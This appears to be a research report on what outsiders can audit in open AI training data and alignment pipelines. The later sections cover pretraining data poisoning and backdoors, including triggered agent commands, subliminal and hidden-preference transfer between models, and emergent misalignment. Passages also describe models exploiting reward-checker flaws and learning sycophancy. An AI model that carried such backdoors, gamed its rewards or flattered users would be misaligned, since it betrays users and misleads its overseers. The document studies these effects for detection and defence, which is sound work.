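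In a variant of the experiment, the team added good examples only in the last 1 percent of base training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training without the special prompt, this model made the bad choice 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the model trained on such documents throughout. A small dataset added late can therefore matter almost as much as a large one spread across the whole run, and a reviewer who samples the pretraining corpus would miss it.

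Pretraining data may also affect how far misbehaviour from later fine-tuning spreads to other areas. In a small artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining and then fine-tuned the model to misbehave in one narrow area. On the hardest task, misbehaviour in other areas rose from about 7 percent when about a third of the pretraining examples were misaligned to about 15 percent when all of them were. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15 and 18 percent.

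### What small models can show about large ones

How often anyone can run such experiments depends on their cost. The table includes Ai2's published training times for Olmicro alongside the other figures, with costs calculated at two dollars per GPU-hour. That rate is probably too low for Olmicro, because Ai2 trained it on newer chips.

| Model | Computing for one run | GPU-hours | One run | Ten seeds |
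|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 275M, pretraining | 1 day on 8 GPUs | 190 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Tice and colleagues' 6.9B models | Not broken down | 20,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Olmicro 2.7B, pretraining | 1 week on 128 GPUs | 21,500 | $43,000 | $430,000 |
| Olmo 3, whole process | 56 days on 1,024 GPUs | 1.4 million | $2.75 million | $27.5 million |

A student could change the data for the smallest Olmicro and repeat the run with ten seeds, but hardly any outsider could afford even one such run for Olmo 3. Most evidence from retraining will therefore come from small models, and it's uncertain how much of that evidence holds for large ones.

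Average scores carry over well from smaller models to larger ones. A trend through the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the 2.7-billion-parameter model's benchmark average to within 0.3 points. The general course of training seems to carry over too. Van der Wal and colleagues identified the two bad 410-million-parameter runs using a method fitted only to models of 31, 70 or 160 million parameters, but they could not do so when they fitted it to the 14-million-parameter models.

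Particular behaviours are less predictable from small models. Pythia models below a billion parameters showed almost no link between word frequency and accuracy, so someone who studied only those models would have missed it. In the stories about moved objects, larger models did better when the owner's belief was false but worse when it was true, so testing only a small model would be misleading about the larger models' weakness.

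*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also put the hopeful result about good examples to a harder test, on larger models. The researchers gave GLM-4.5-Air and Gemma 3 27B extra mid-training on documents about a charter of rules for AI. Later training demonstrated some of the rules and left out others. Both models fully learned the demonstrated rules, but the charter documents helped only weakly with the rest. They helped even less when the researchers replaced examples of models following those rules with general descriptions of such models. Model size may not explain the weak effect, because the training and tests also differed from those of Tice and colleagues.

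## What can outsiders check when the alignment process is public?

Tice and colleagues could give all their models the same post-training because Ai2 had published data and a recipe for it. Most developers keep this work private, although it shapes how an assistant treats its users. An alignment process has six parts that a developer can publish:

1. A statement of intended behaviour, which can be anything from a list of skills to a long code of conduct.
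2. Example conversations for SFT, with a record of who or what wrote the answers.
3. Preference pairs, with the rule or judge that ranked the two answers.
4. Reward programs, which score the model's own answers during reinforcement learning.
5. Training environments, such as the search engine that an agent uses while it practises.
6. A checkpoint after each stage.

Someone who has all six can compare what the developer wanted with what it taught, and then with how the model behaved.

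### What a preference pair teaches

DPO is the stage where the data is easiest to misread. For a prompt x with a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, training lowers

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)) − log(π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)) ] )

- π(c|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer c to prompt x.
- π₀(c|x) is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The ratio of the two is above 1 if training has made the answer more likely.
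- The difference in square brackets measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.
- β is a fixed number. The larger it is, the sooner the loss levels off, which keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Before training, both ratios are 1, the difference is 0, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

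The formula doesn't include the judge's reason for preferring one answer. If the chosen answers are usually longer or have more bullet points, the model can lower its loss by writing that way too. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested this on one dataset with planted biases and another in which real annotators favoured length and formatting. Every model trained with DPO learned the bias in every setting tested. An auditor therefore has to compare the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, because the chosen answers alone don't show what the model will learn.

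### Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) publishes the whole post-training recipe for assistants with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Ai2 built them on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, so outsiders can inspect everything Ai2 did but not the pretraining data.

The team collected about 23 million prompts and used 939,344 of them for SFT. Of these, 100,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. For many others, the team asked GPT-4o to write a problem from the point of view of one of about 250,000 invented personas. The team left out ShareGPT, a popular collection of shared chats, because the users had never agreed to let their chats be used for training. The team kept existing answers by people or strong models and had GPT-4o write most of the missing ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers to the new Python problems.

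To build the preference pairs, the team had four models from a pool answer each prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen answer, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. In some pairs, one answer came from Tülu 3's own SFT checkpoint. The team divided each log ratio in the DPO formula by the answer's length in tokens to counter the bias towards long answers.

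Reinforcement learning used 29,946 prompts. The reward programs check maths answers, as in Olmo 3, and constraints such as "exactly 3 paragraphs", giving 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Half of the prompts came from the training questions of two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and the team showed the model the same kind of worked examples that the tests use. This is legitimate because the test questions are separate, but an outsider who knows about it will attribute some of the 8-billion-parameter model's rise on GSM8K, from 84.3 to 87.6, to practice with the format.

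Ai2 released the data for all three stages, the code, and checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning at each size.

### Dolci

Ettinger and colleagues reused many of Tülu 3's prompts for Olmo 3's Dolci datasets, but had different models answer them and ranked the answers differently.

| | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources of SFT answers | People, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 | Ai2's earlier data, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 for some tool use |
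| What ranked the pairs | GPT-4o | Model size | Model size, GPT-4.1 |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 29,946 | 104,869 | 171,950 |
| What earned a reward | Maths answers, constraints | Also code tests and a judge's marks for chat | The same as Think |

Under the "model size" rule, the large Qwen model's answer always counts as better than the small one's. The large model averaged 83.2 on the team's tests and the small one 35.1, so the ranking is probably right most of the time. When the team used the large model's answers for more SFT, a development model's average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When it instead paired the same answers with the small model's, the average rose to 72.9.

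For Instruct, the team added pairs ranked by GPT-4.1. At first these didn't help, probably because every model in the pool answered so well that the chosen and rejected answers differed too little to learn from. The team then made sure the pool included weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Both ranking methods also favoured long answers, so the team kept only chat pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens, accepting lower maths scores in exchange for shorter replies.

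Ai2 used Qwen 3 32B to judge chat answers in the reinforcement learning stage and published the judge's instructions. Anyone can download this model, so an outsider can have it grade an answer again. Nobody will be able to repeat Tülu 3's ratings once OpenAI retires the version of GPT-4o that produced them.

### A search engine that outsiders can run

An agent's training also depends on its environment. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from 1 December 2026, presents a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers research questions by searching, reading and writing. Such agents usually train on the live web through a commercial search service, and a single training run can make about 10 million queries. An outsider can't reproduce the results of those searches later, because the pages and their ranking will have changed.

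Ai2 collected web pages in advance and served them from its own machines during training. It has released these simulated environments, along with the weights, the data and the software that creates such environments and their questions and grading criteria. An auditor can enter a query and see what the agent would have seen, which would help if the agent turned out to favour a certain kind of source. Repeating the training is also much cheaper, since search fees in Ai2's experiments came to $17.52, compared with $4,548 on the live web.

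### Faults that people have found in the answers

When preference pairs are public, anyone can count how often they reward agreement with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports such a count for the Instruct pairs in Dolci, using the pairs in which the user expresses a view and exactly one of the two answers agrees with it.

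| The user's view | Pairs | Agreeing answer marked as better (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3 |
| Impossible to verify | 822 | 49.6 |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6 |

So these pairs mostly teach the model to correct a user who is wrong. About 400 pairs are exceptions, few enough for one person to read. The rest of the data could still be a source of sycophancy. Huang and Cai found that much of it arises before post-training, and a model can also learn it from pairs that look neutral. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored datasets with a measure of sycophancy taken from Tülu 3's internal values. SFT sets of school maths and Python problems scored highest, above every preference set. Maths problems contain few opinions to agree with, so the measure may be detecting something else, such as a general eagerness to comply.

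Pairs labelled by people contain plain mistakes as well. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for them in HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic. Reading every pair with a strong model would be expensive, so they first narrowed the search:

1. For each pair, find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. Ask a small language model how probable the human label is, with and without one of these neighbours as an example.
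3. Compute Δ = log P(label, with neighbour) − log P(label, without). If Δ is strongly negative, the two labels seem to contradict each other.
4. Flag pairs whose average Δ stands out from that of their neighbours, and have Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each with the neighbour that contradicts it most.

Scoring the whole dataset took under ten GPU-hours, or about $20. The flagged pairs contained 2.2 times as many confirmed errors as a random sample. The team used a similar method on HelpSteer2, a set of answers with human grades. Gemini confirmed errors in 18 of 70 flagged cases and 4 of 70 random ones. Some answers had top grades despite invented citations or wrong dates.

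"Confirmed" here means that Gemini's judgment differed from a person's. That is fairly convincing evidence of an error when the issue is a wrong date, but less so when it is which answer does more harm. Fixing or removing the flagged pairs and retraining the model raised its overall agreement with the labels by only about half a percentage point.

Faults of style are easier to establish. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on GPT-4o's rankings wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on rankings by model size. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searched 10,000 of Tülu 3's SFT examples for features of prompts and answers that occur together. It found that maths prompts went with the word "hope", because many of the answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tülu 3 learned to write the phrase, while Meta's own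 assistant, built on the same base model, never did.

An auditor can also start from a strange answer the model gives. The method in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) retrieves the 1,000 training answers most similar to it and counts the features their prompts share. From these, the auditor can guess what triggers the behaviour. Unlike the search for odd correlations that found the phrase about hope, this method requires someone to notice the odd behaviour first.

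### Errors in reward programs

Reward programs are the part of the process most like ordinary software, and they have similar bugs. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors in *Checking the Checkers*. Programs that check maths answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Code tests more often err by accepting wrong answers. For 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Language models used as judges have approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

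How much harm an error does depends on its kind. Suppose a program rewards a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, at random. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b, so the difference is

J = 1 − a − b

Reinforcement learning compares each answer with the average of its group, so only this difference matters, and random errors mostly make learning slower. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions (J = 0.2). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a maths benchmark, compared with 76 percent without errors. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30 percent.

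Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much worse. In a controlled experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the trained model solved 0.6 percent of the problems instead of 85.6 percent. A different trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage. With a judge that scored stock openings too highly, 94 percent of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

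If the program is public, an auditor can look for such triggers without training anything. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, a software security technique in which the tester feeds a program many odd inputs and examines the ones it accepts. People also report errors as they do for other software. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points to the public issue tracker of EvalPlus, a collection of coding tests, where users have documented wrong tests and wrong reference solutions for individual tasks.

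Olmo 3's code rewards would be a good target for an outside audit. For several of the sources, language models rewrote the problem, then wrote a solution and tests. Ettinger and colleagues kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80 percent of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. If the solution has a bug, this procedure can delete the only test that catches it. An outsider could find such cases by solving the problems independently and running the remaining tests.

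### Which models wrote the answers

The two papers name the models that generated most of their data, which matters because a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's behavior. For about 200,000 of the tool-use conversations in Dolci, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 generated the user's request, the assistant's actions and even the tool's replies, so those replies are not real data.

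It's harder to check the lists against the data. Both teams deleted answers that mention other developers so that their models wouldn't introduce themselves as ChatGPT. This is sensible for training, but it removes the most obvious clue to where an answer came from, so outsiders mostly have to trust the documentation.

A dataset's documentation often leads to another dataset. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), developers build most new open post-training datasets by rewriting or combining older ones, or by writing new answers to their prompts. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) starts from 83 popular datasets and uses AI agents to read papers and project pages and trace which dataset came from which. The resulting family tree could show where a faulty example has spread, but it will lack any source that the documentation omits.

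### From a written rule to a model's behaviour

For example, outsiders can follow refusals in Tülu 3 through every stage of the alignment process. The written rule is a taxonomy of requests that the model shouldn't simply fulfil. It covers unsafe requests, incomplete requests, requests the model can't carry out, questions with no settled answer, and questions that treat the model as a person.

The SFT data contains 10,983 examples based on this taxonomy and another 100,000 about harmful requests and attempts to get around safety training. Together they make up about 12 percent of the mix. These examples did teach the model to follow the rule. When Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model without them, it averaged 74.7 on six safety tests instead of 93.1, while most other skills stayed about the same.

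The preference stage used many of the same prompts, but GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, not for safety. The table shows the safety scores after each stage, alongside Olmo 3's. The two papers' tests may differ, so scores are best compared within a model family.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
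| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

DPO lowered the score at all three sizes of Tülu 3. One plausible explanation is that judging answers on helpfulness and obedience sometimes favors the one that complies with a bad request. Anyone can test this by counting how often, in the pairs with safety prompts, the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. The next step would be to remove those pairs and repeat the DPO stage. That stage took Ai2 ten hours on eight GPUs for the smallest model, or about $160 at $2 per GPU-hour, so a student could repeat it.

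*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports something similar in Dolci, where several examples teach the model to comply with unsafe requests. It also reports worse results on safety benchmarks after DPO. Ai2's own safety scores drop after DPO for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model but not for the smaller one, so the effect may depend on the tests or the model's size.

The low scores for Think have a different origin. Think 7B and Instruct 7B learned from nearly the same safety prompts, which made up about 4 and 5 percent of their SFT examples, but DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers for Think. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and trained on a mix that builds on Ai2's earlier assistant data, and it scored 24 points higher after SFT. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers scored 63.6 on the same tests, close to Think. Think seems to have learned R1's standard for refusing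 requests, although it also differs from Instruct in reasoning at length before it answers. Someone could test this by replacing R1's answers to the safety prompts and repeating the SFT.

### Developers that publish rules but not data

Several large companies do the opposite of Ai2 and publish detailed rules but not the training data. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. It ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from businesses that build on the model, and ranks those instructions above the user's. It also illustrates many rules with good and bad replies. Anthropic published a list of principles for Claude in 2023 and a much longer constitution in January 2026. The constitution explains the reasons behind the rules and leaves more to the model's judgement. Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to generate training data, but outsiders can't see that data.

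Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when THE Journal reported on it in September 2026 (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*), so outsiders could comment on the text but had no model trained on it to test.

For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, an outsider can write prompts that make a rule hard to follow and grade the replies. Specific rules are easier to test than appeals to good judgement, over which graders may disagree. But if a model breaks a rule, the outsider can't tell whether the training data had no examples of the rule, had examples that contradicted it, or had good examples whose effect a later reward undid. With Tülu 3, an outsider can investigate all three possibilities, but Ai2's written rules are much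 less detailed. Its list of target skills and taxonomy of refusals barely cover how the model should discuss politics, for instance, so outsiders have less to hold the developer to.

When the rules are public, people outside the company can also help write them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. The resulting constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about as well on language and maths. Anthropic published the votes, so outsiders can check how it turned them into rules, which involved merging and rewording many statements, but it trained the model on those rules internally.

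The makers of Apertus, a Swiss model, wrote a charter that draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and surveyed Swiss residents about its principles. A language model then used the charter to score answers on contested topics during post-training. Because Apertus is fully open, outsiders can see how the charter was used in training and check whether the scores fit it. They can't learn from the survey whether the residents would have scored the answers the same way, since people who agree on a principle often disagree about how to apply it.

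### What even an open process leaves out

The biggest gap is in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data. The Olmo 3 release lists the prompts, reward code, logs and checkpoints for this stage, but not the answers that earned the rewards. The Think models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, so storing them all would take a lot of space. If a model exploited a flaw in the reward code for a few hundred training steps and then stopped, those answers would be the best evidence of it.

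An outsider can use a checkpoint to generate new answers to the same prompts, but they won't match the ones produced during training. To save time, Ettinger and colleagues updated the weights while answers were still in progress, so one version of the model could begin an answer and a later version finish it, and no saved checkpoint corresponds to that mix of versions.

Developers could replace closed judges with open-weight ones with little loss in performance. Lambert and colleagues compared several judges on the same 10,000 prompts. Models trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3, and those trained on ratings by Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, averaged 57.2. The team chose GPT-4o because it was convenient and cheap. With an open-weight judge, outsiders could at least repeat the ratings and vary the instructions, though they still couldn't see what had shaped the judge.

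When people do the ranking, the instructions they followed are rarely public, which limits audits such as the one by Song and colleagues. A label that looks like a mistake may be what the instructions called for, in which case the fault is in the instructions.

Some alignment decisions are never recorded as data. The Olmo 3 team chose its final Instruct models partly by "vibe tests", in which staff put questions to each candidate and judged the replies informally. Staff almost always preferred the shorter, more direct model, and the team gave up some benchmark points to get it. That judgement may well have been right, but outsiders cannot check it as they could check a reward program.

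## What can stay hidden in data that anyone can read?

A fault can go unnoticed in a public corpus even if many people download and search it. It may be in only a few hundred documents among more than a billion, or it may come from the combined effect of examples that each look harmless. In data poisoning, someone deliberately plants documents so that a model trained on them misbehaves. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, because ordinary tests won't include the trigger.

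### How many planted documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest on 260 billion tokens. They planted documents in the training data to create a harmless backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is e^L for the loss L and rises as text gets harder to predict. An increase of more than 50 means the text is visibly broken. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor didn't work.

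For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed is roughly constant instead, large models are easier targets, because a bigger corpus offers more places to plant text.

The number of planted documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the team continued training Pythia from its public halfway checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. These experiments don't establish whether 250 web pages can make a finished assistant dangerous. The team didn't put its poisoned pretrained models through post-training,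 further training on clean text weakened the language switch, and more complex behaviours may need more documents.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a serious backdoor, one that makes an agent run an attacker's command, through both pretraining and post-training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean post-training modelled on Olmo 3's to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. With about 500,000 planted documents, or 0.1 percent of the corpus, and a trigger string ordinary enough to appear in a user's own request, the largest agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on 10.5 percent.

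With only 2,500 documents and the rare string, the figure was 1.4 percent. This was a single run, but it suggests that this behaviour takes far more than 250 documents. However, the attack worked better on larger models, and 4 billion parameters is still small. Benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent.

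### The chance of finding them by reading

Suppose that 250 of Dolma 3's 1.26 billion different documents are planted, that the developer has published everything it used, and that an auditor reads n documents chosen at random from all N. Then

expected number seen = 250 · n/N

chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − n/N)²⁵⁰

A uniform sample of 5.68 million documents, as many as Matlin and colleagues scored, would contain 1.1 planted documents on average, and there would be a 32 percent chance that it contained none. To get a 95 percent chance of at least one, the auditor needs

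n = N · (1 − 0.05^(1/250)) ≈ 15.0 million

The last column of the table assumes one minute per document and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Documents read | Expected number of planted documents | Chance of at least one (%) | Working years for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.2 | 18 | 8 |
| 5.68 million | 1.1 | 68 | 47 |
| 15.0 million | 3.0 | 95 | 125 |
| 1.26 billion (all) | 250 | 100 | 10,500 |

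Running a language model over the 15 million documents would cost about $3,000, at 2,000 tokens per document and 10 cents per million tokens. So the harder problem is recognising a planted document. A document that ends in gibberish does not stand out, because the web is full of broken pages. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical text.

False alarms are a problem in the search for personal data, and a worse one here because planted documents are so rare. Even if a model caught all 250 planted documents, false alarms would outnumber real finds if it flagged more than one harmless document in five million. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes the same problem for a method that looks for poisoned documents in the collections that chatbots search.

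Open data helps a great deal once someone has a suspicion. An exact search can show that 250 unrelated pages share a strange phrase, which is much more suspicious than one page containing it. Such a search doesn't work if the trigger is a common word.

### Screening text by its source

Developers can also try to keep planted text out. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text that a stranger posts as a comment on a web page would end up in a corpus like Dolma 3. Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of crawled pages. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 percent of the comments the researchers inserted in a simulation, and 5.5 percent of those pages passed Ai2's filters. Multiplying the three gives 0.13 percent of all crawled pages, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067 percent share of the documents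 in Dolma 3.

Removing duplicates made no difference. The step compares whole documents, so two different articles with the same comment still count as different documents. Graf and colleagues suggest screening by source instead. A developer could filter comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare crawls of the same page from different dates. They didn't measure how well these methods work. Outsiders can test them on Dolma 3 because Ai2 published its filters, but attackers can run those filters too.

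The team also trained models on planted opinions, such as that one car brand is better than another. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text at 0.1 percent of tokens raised the preference for the favoured name by 19 points. After clean SFT, only 2.6 points of that increase remained, and smaller models kept more of the effect. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with backdoors surviving better in larger models. Both results may be right, since an opinion about cars is very different from a triggered command, but a developer can't count on post-training to clean up a poisoned corpus.

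### A preference that passes through numbers

With planted documents, an auditor at least has something to find. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which no single example seems to contain the fault. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
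2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without mentioning owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

Because any fine-tuning on numbers might change a model's favourite animal, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) used control students that learned from a teacher with neutral instructions. Students picked up a teacher's favourite animal from all ten kinds of data tested, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories, although the strength of the effect varied a lot. From the summaries, they picked up a preference for whales almost every time but never one for giraffes.

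Another objection is that the filters missed something. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised this with Scientific American. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from.

### Why teacher and student need the same starting point

The effect mostly disappears when the teacher and student come from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why, and a simple version takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher is the starting model with its weights shifted slightly by Δ_T. Its outputs then change by about J · Δ_T, where J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. The student has the same starting weights and takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights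 move by

Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ_T

and multiplying the two shifts together gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · |J · Δ_T|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem gives only the direction of one small step, so it doesn't show that the student moves far enough for anyone to notice.

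Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the teacher's internal values, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, the student picked up almost none of the preference. OLMo 3's vectors made number lists written by Qwen harder for OLMo 3 to predict, which fits the failure to transfer between model families.

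Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student that named the wolf 50 percent of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as the training. Without those instructions, the rate was only 13 percent, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model. They saw no effect when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method worked clearly in only one of four models and failed to pass on a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans.

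But full fine-tuning isn't reliable protection. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named the cat 3 percent of the time with full fine-tuning and 87 percent of the time with the smallest add-on. More lists strengthened the effect, and with far more, even fully fine-tuned students picked up the preference.

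This kind of transfer is probably a minor risk for Olmo 3, since most of its SFT answers came from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Tülu 3's preference pairs are a more natural place to look for it, because some of the answers in them came from Tülu 3's own SFT checkpoint.

### Ordinary answers with a hidden preference

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a related effect that does cross between model families. A teacher model with a hidden liking for something, such as the United Kingdom, gave short answers to everyday requests. The team removed every answer in which a pattern search or a language model found a trace of that liking. Student models from other families, including OLMo 2, still picked up the liking from the remaining answers. The team then tried to detect the problem in the data and in the trained models.

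| Check | Tested on | Result | Does an outsider need the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word counts | An older, cruder backdoor dataset | Flagged 100% of planted examples | Yes |
| Unusual word counts | Hidden-preference data | Flagged 4.1 to 5.1%, against 3.6% of clean data | Yes |
| A language model looking for suspicious themes | Hidden-preference data | Flagged 0.1 to 1.2%, against 7.8% of clean data | Yes |
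| A language model that knows the hidden preference | Hidden-preference data | Flagged 1.4 to 5.8% | Yes |
| Direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" | A model trained on the data | Flagged in 100% of tests, against 30% for a clean model | No |
| Petri, an automated auditing program | A model trained on the data | Little difference from a clean model | No |

Removing the flagged examples didn't stop the transfer. Questioning the finished model was the most effective check and needs no open data, but it also flagged a clean model 30 percent of the time, so its result is weak evidence on its own. This check did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. More reassuringly, the strength of the effect depended on the share of affected examples rather than their number, so mixing in clean data should weaken it.

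People may be able to recognise such a dataset even if nobody can clean it example by example. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces that human readers and language models can often identify. In the British dataset, for instance, one answer listed "bin liners" among the things people forget for a party. Shah, Chooi and colleagues conclude in *Covert Influence Between Language Models* that influence hidden in number lists is harder for people to detect but transfers poorly between model families, while influence hidden in ordinary language transfers more easily and leaves more traces.

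They also used a score that an auditor could apply to open data. For an answer with tokens r₁ … rₙ to a prompt p, and a suspected hidden instruction s, it is

score = (1/n) · Σₜ [log P(rₜ | p, s, earlier tokens) − log P(rₜ | p, earlier tokens)]

The score is high if the instruction makes the answer more likely. For most animals, students trained on the lowest-scoring number lists picked up almost nothing. But the auditor must first guess the instruction, and needs the teacher's weights to compute the probabilities.

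Egan and colleagues' method doesn't require a guess. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the changes in the weights. Each dataset's subject changes the weights in its own way, but a hidden trait should change them similarly every time. The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across datasets. A trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100, while a skill with an average change of 5 and a variance of 4 scores 1.25. When the team greatly amplified the direction it found, the model began to mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with little loss of skill.

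The tests covered only animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model, and the method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait. An outside auditor would also need several open datasets written by the same teacher. Dolci might qualify, since QwQ-32B wrote answers on several subjects, but the auditor would have to fine-tune the Qwen model that QwQ came from, because Olmo started from different weights.

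Selecting certain pairs from an existing preference dataset can be enough to give the selected data a hidden trait, even if none of the pairs were written for that purpose. Each pair is genuine, so an auditor who reads them one at a time may find nothing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that recovers instructions resembling the hidden trait from such a selection, with randomly chosen pairs as the control. If the developer has also published the full dataset it selected from, an auditor can compare the pairs it kept with those it left out.

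### When the fault is visible but its effect is not

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it became misaligned far outside programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but stronger on some test questions than others. A programmer who reviewed the training data would have seen the security holes, but would probably have expected nothing worse than a model that writes bad code.

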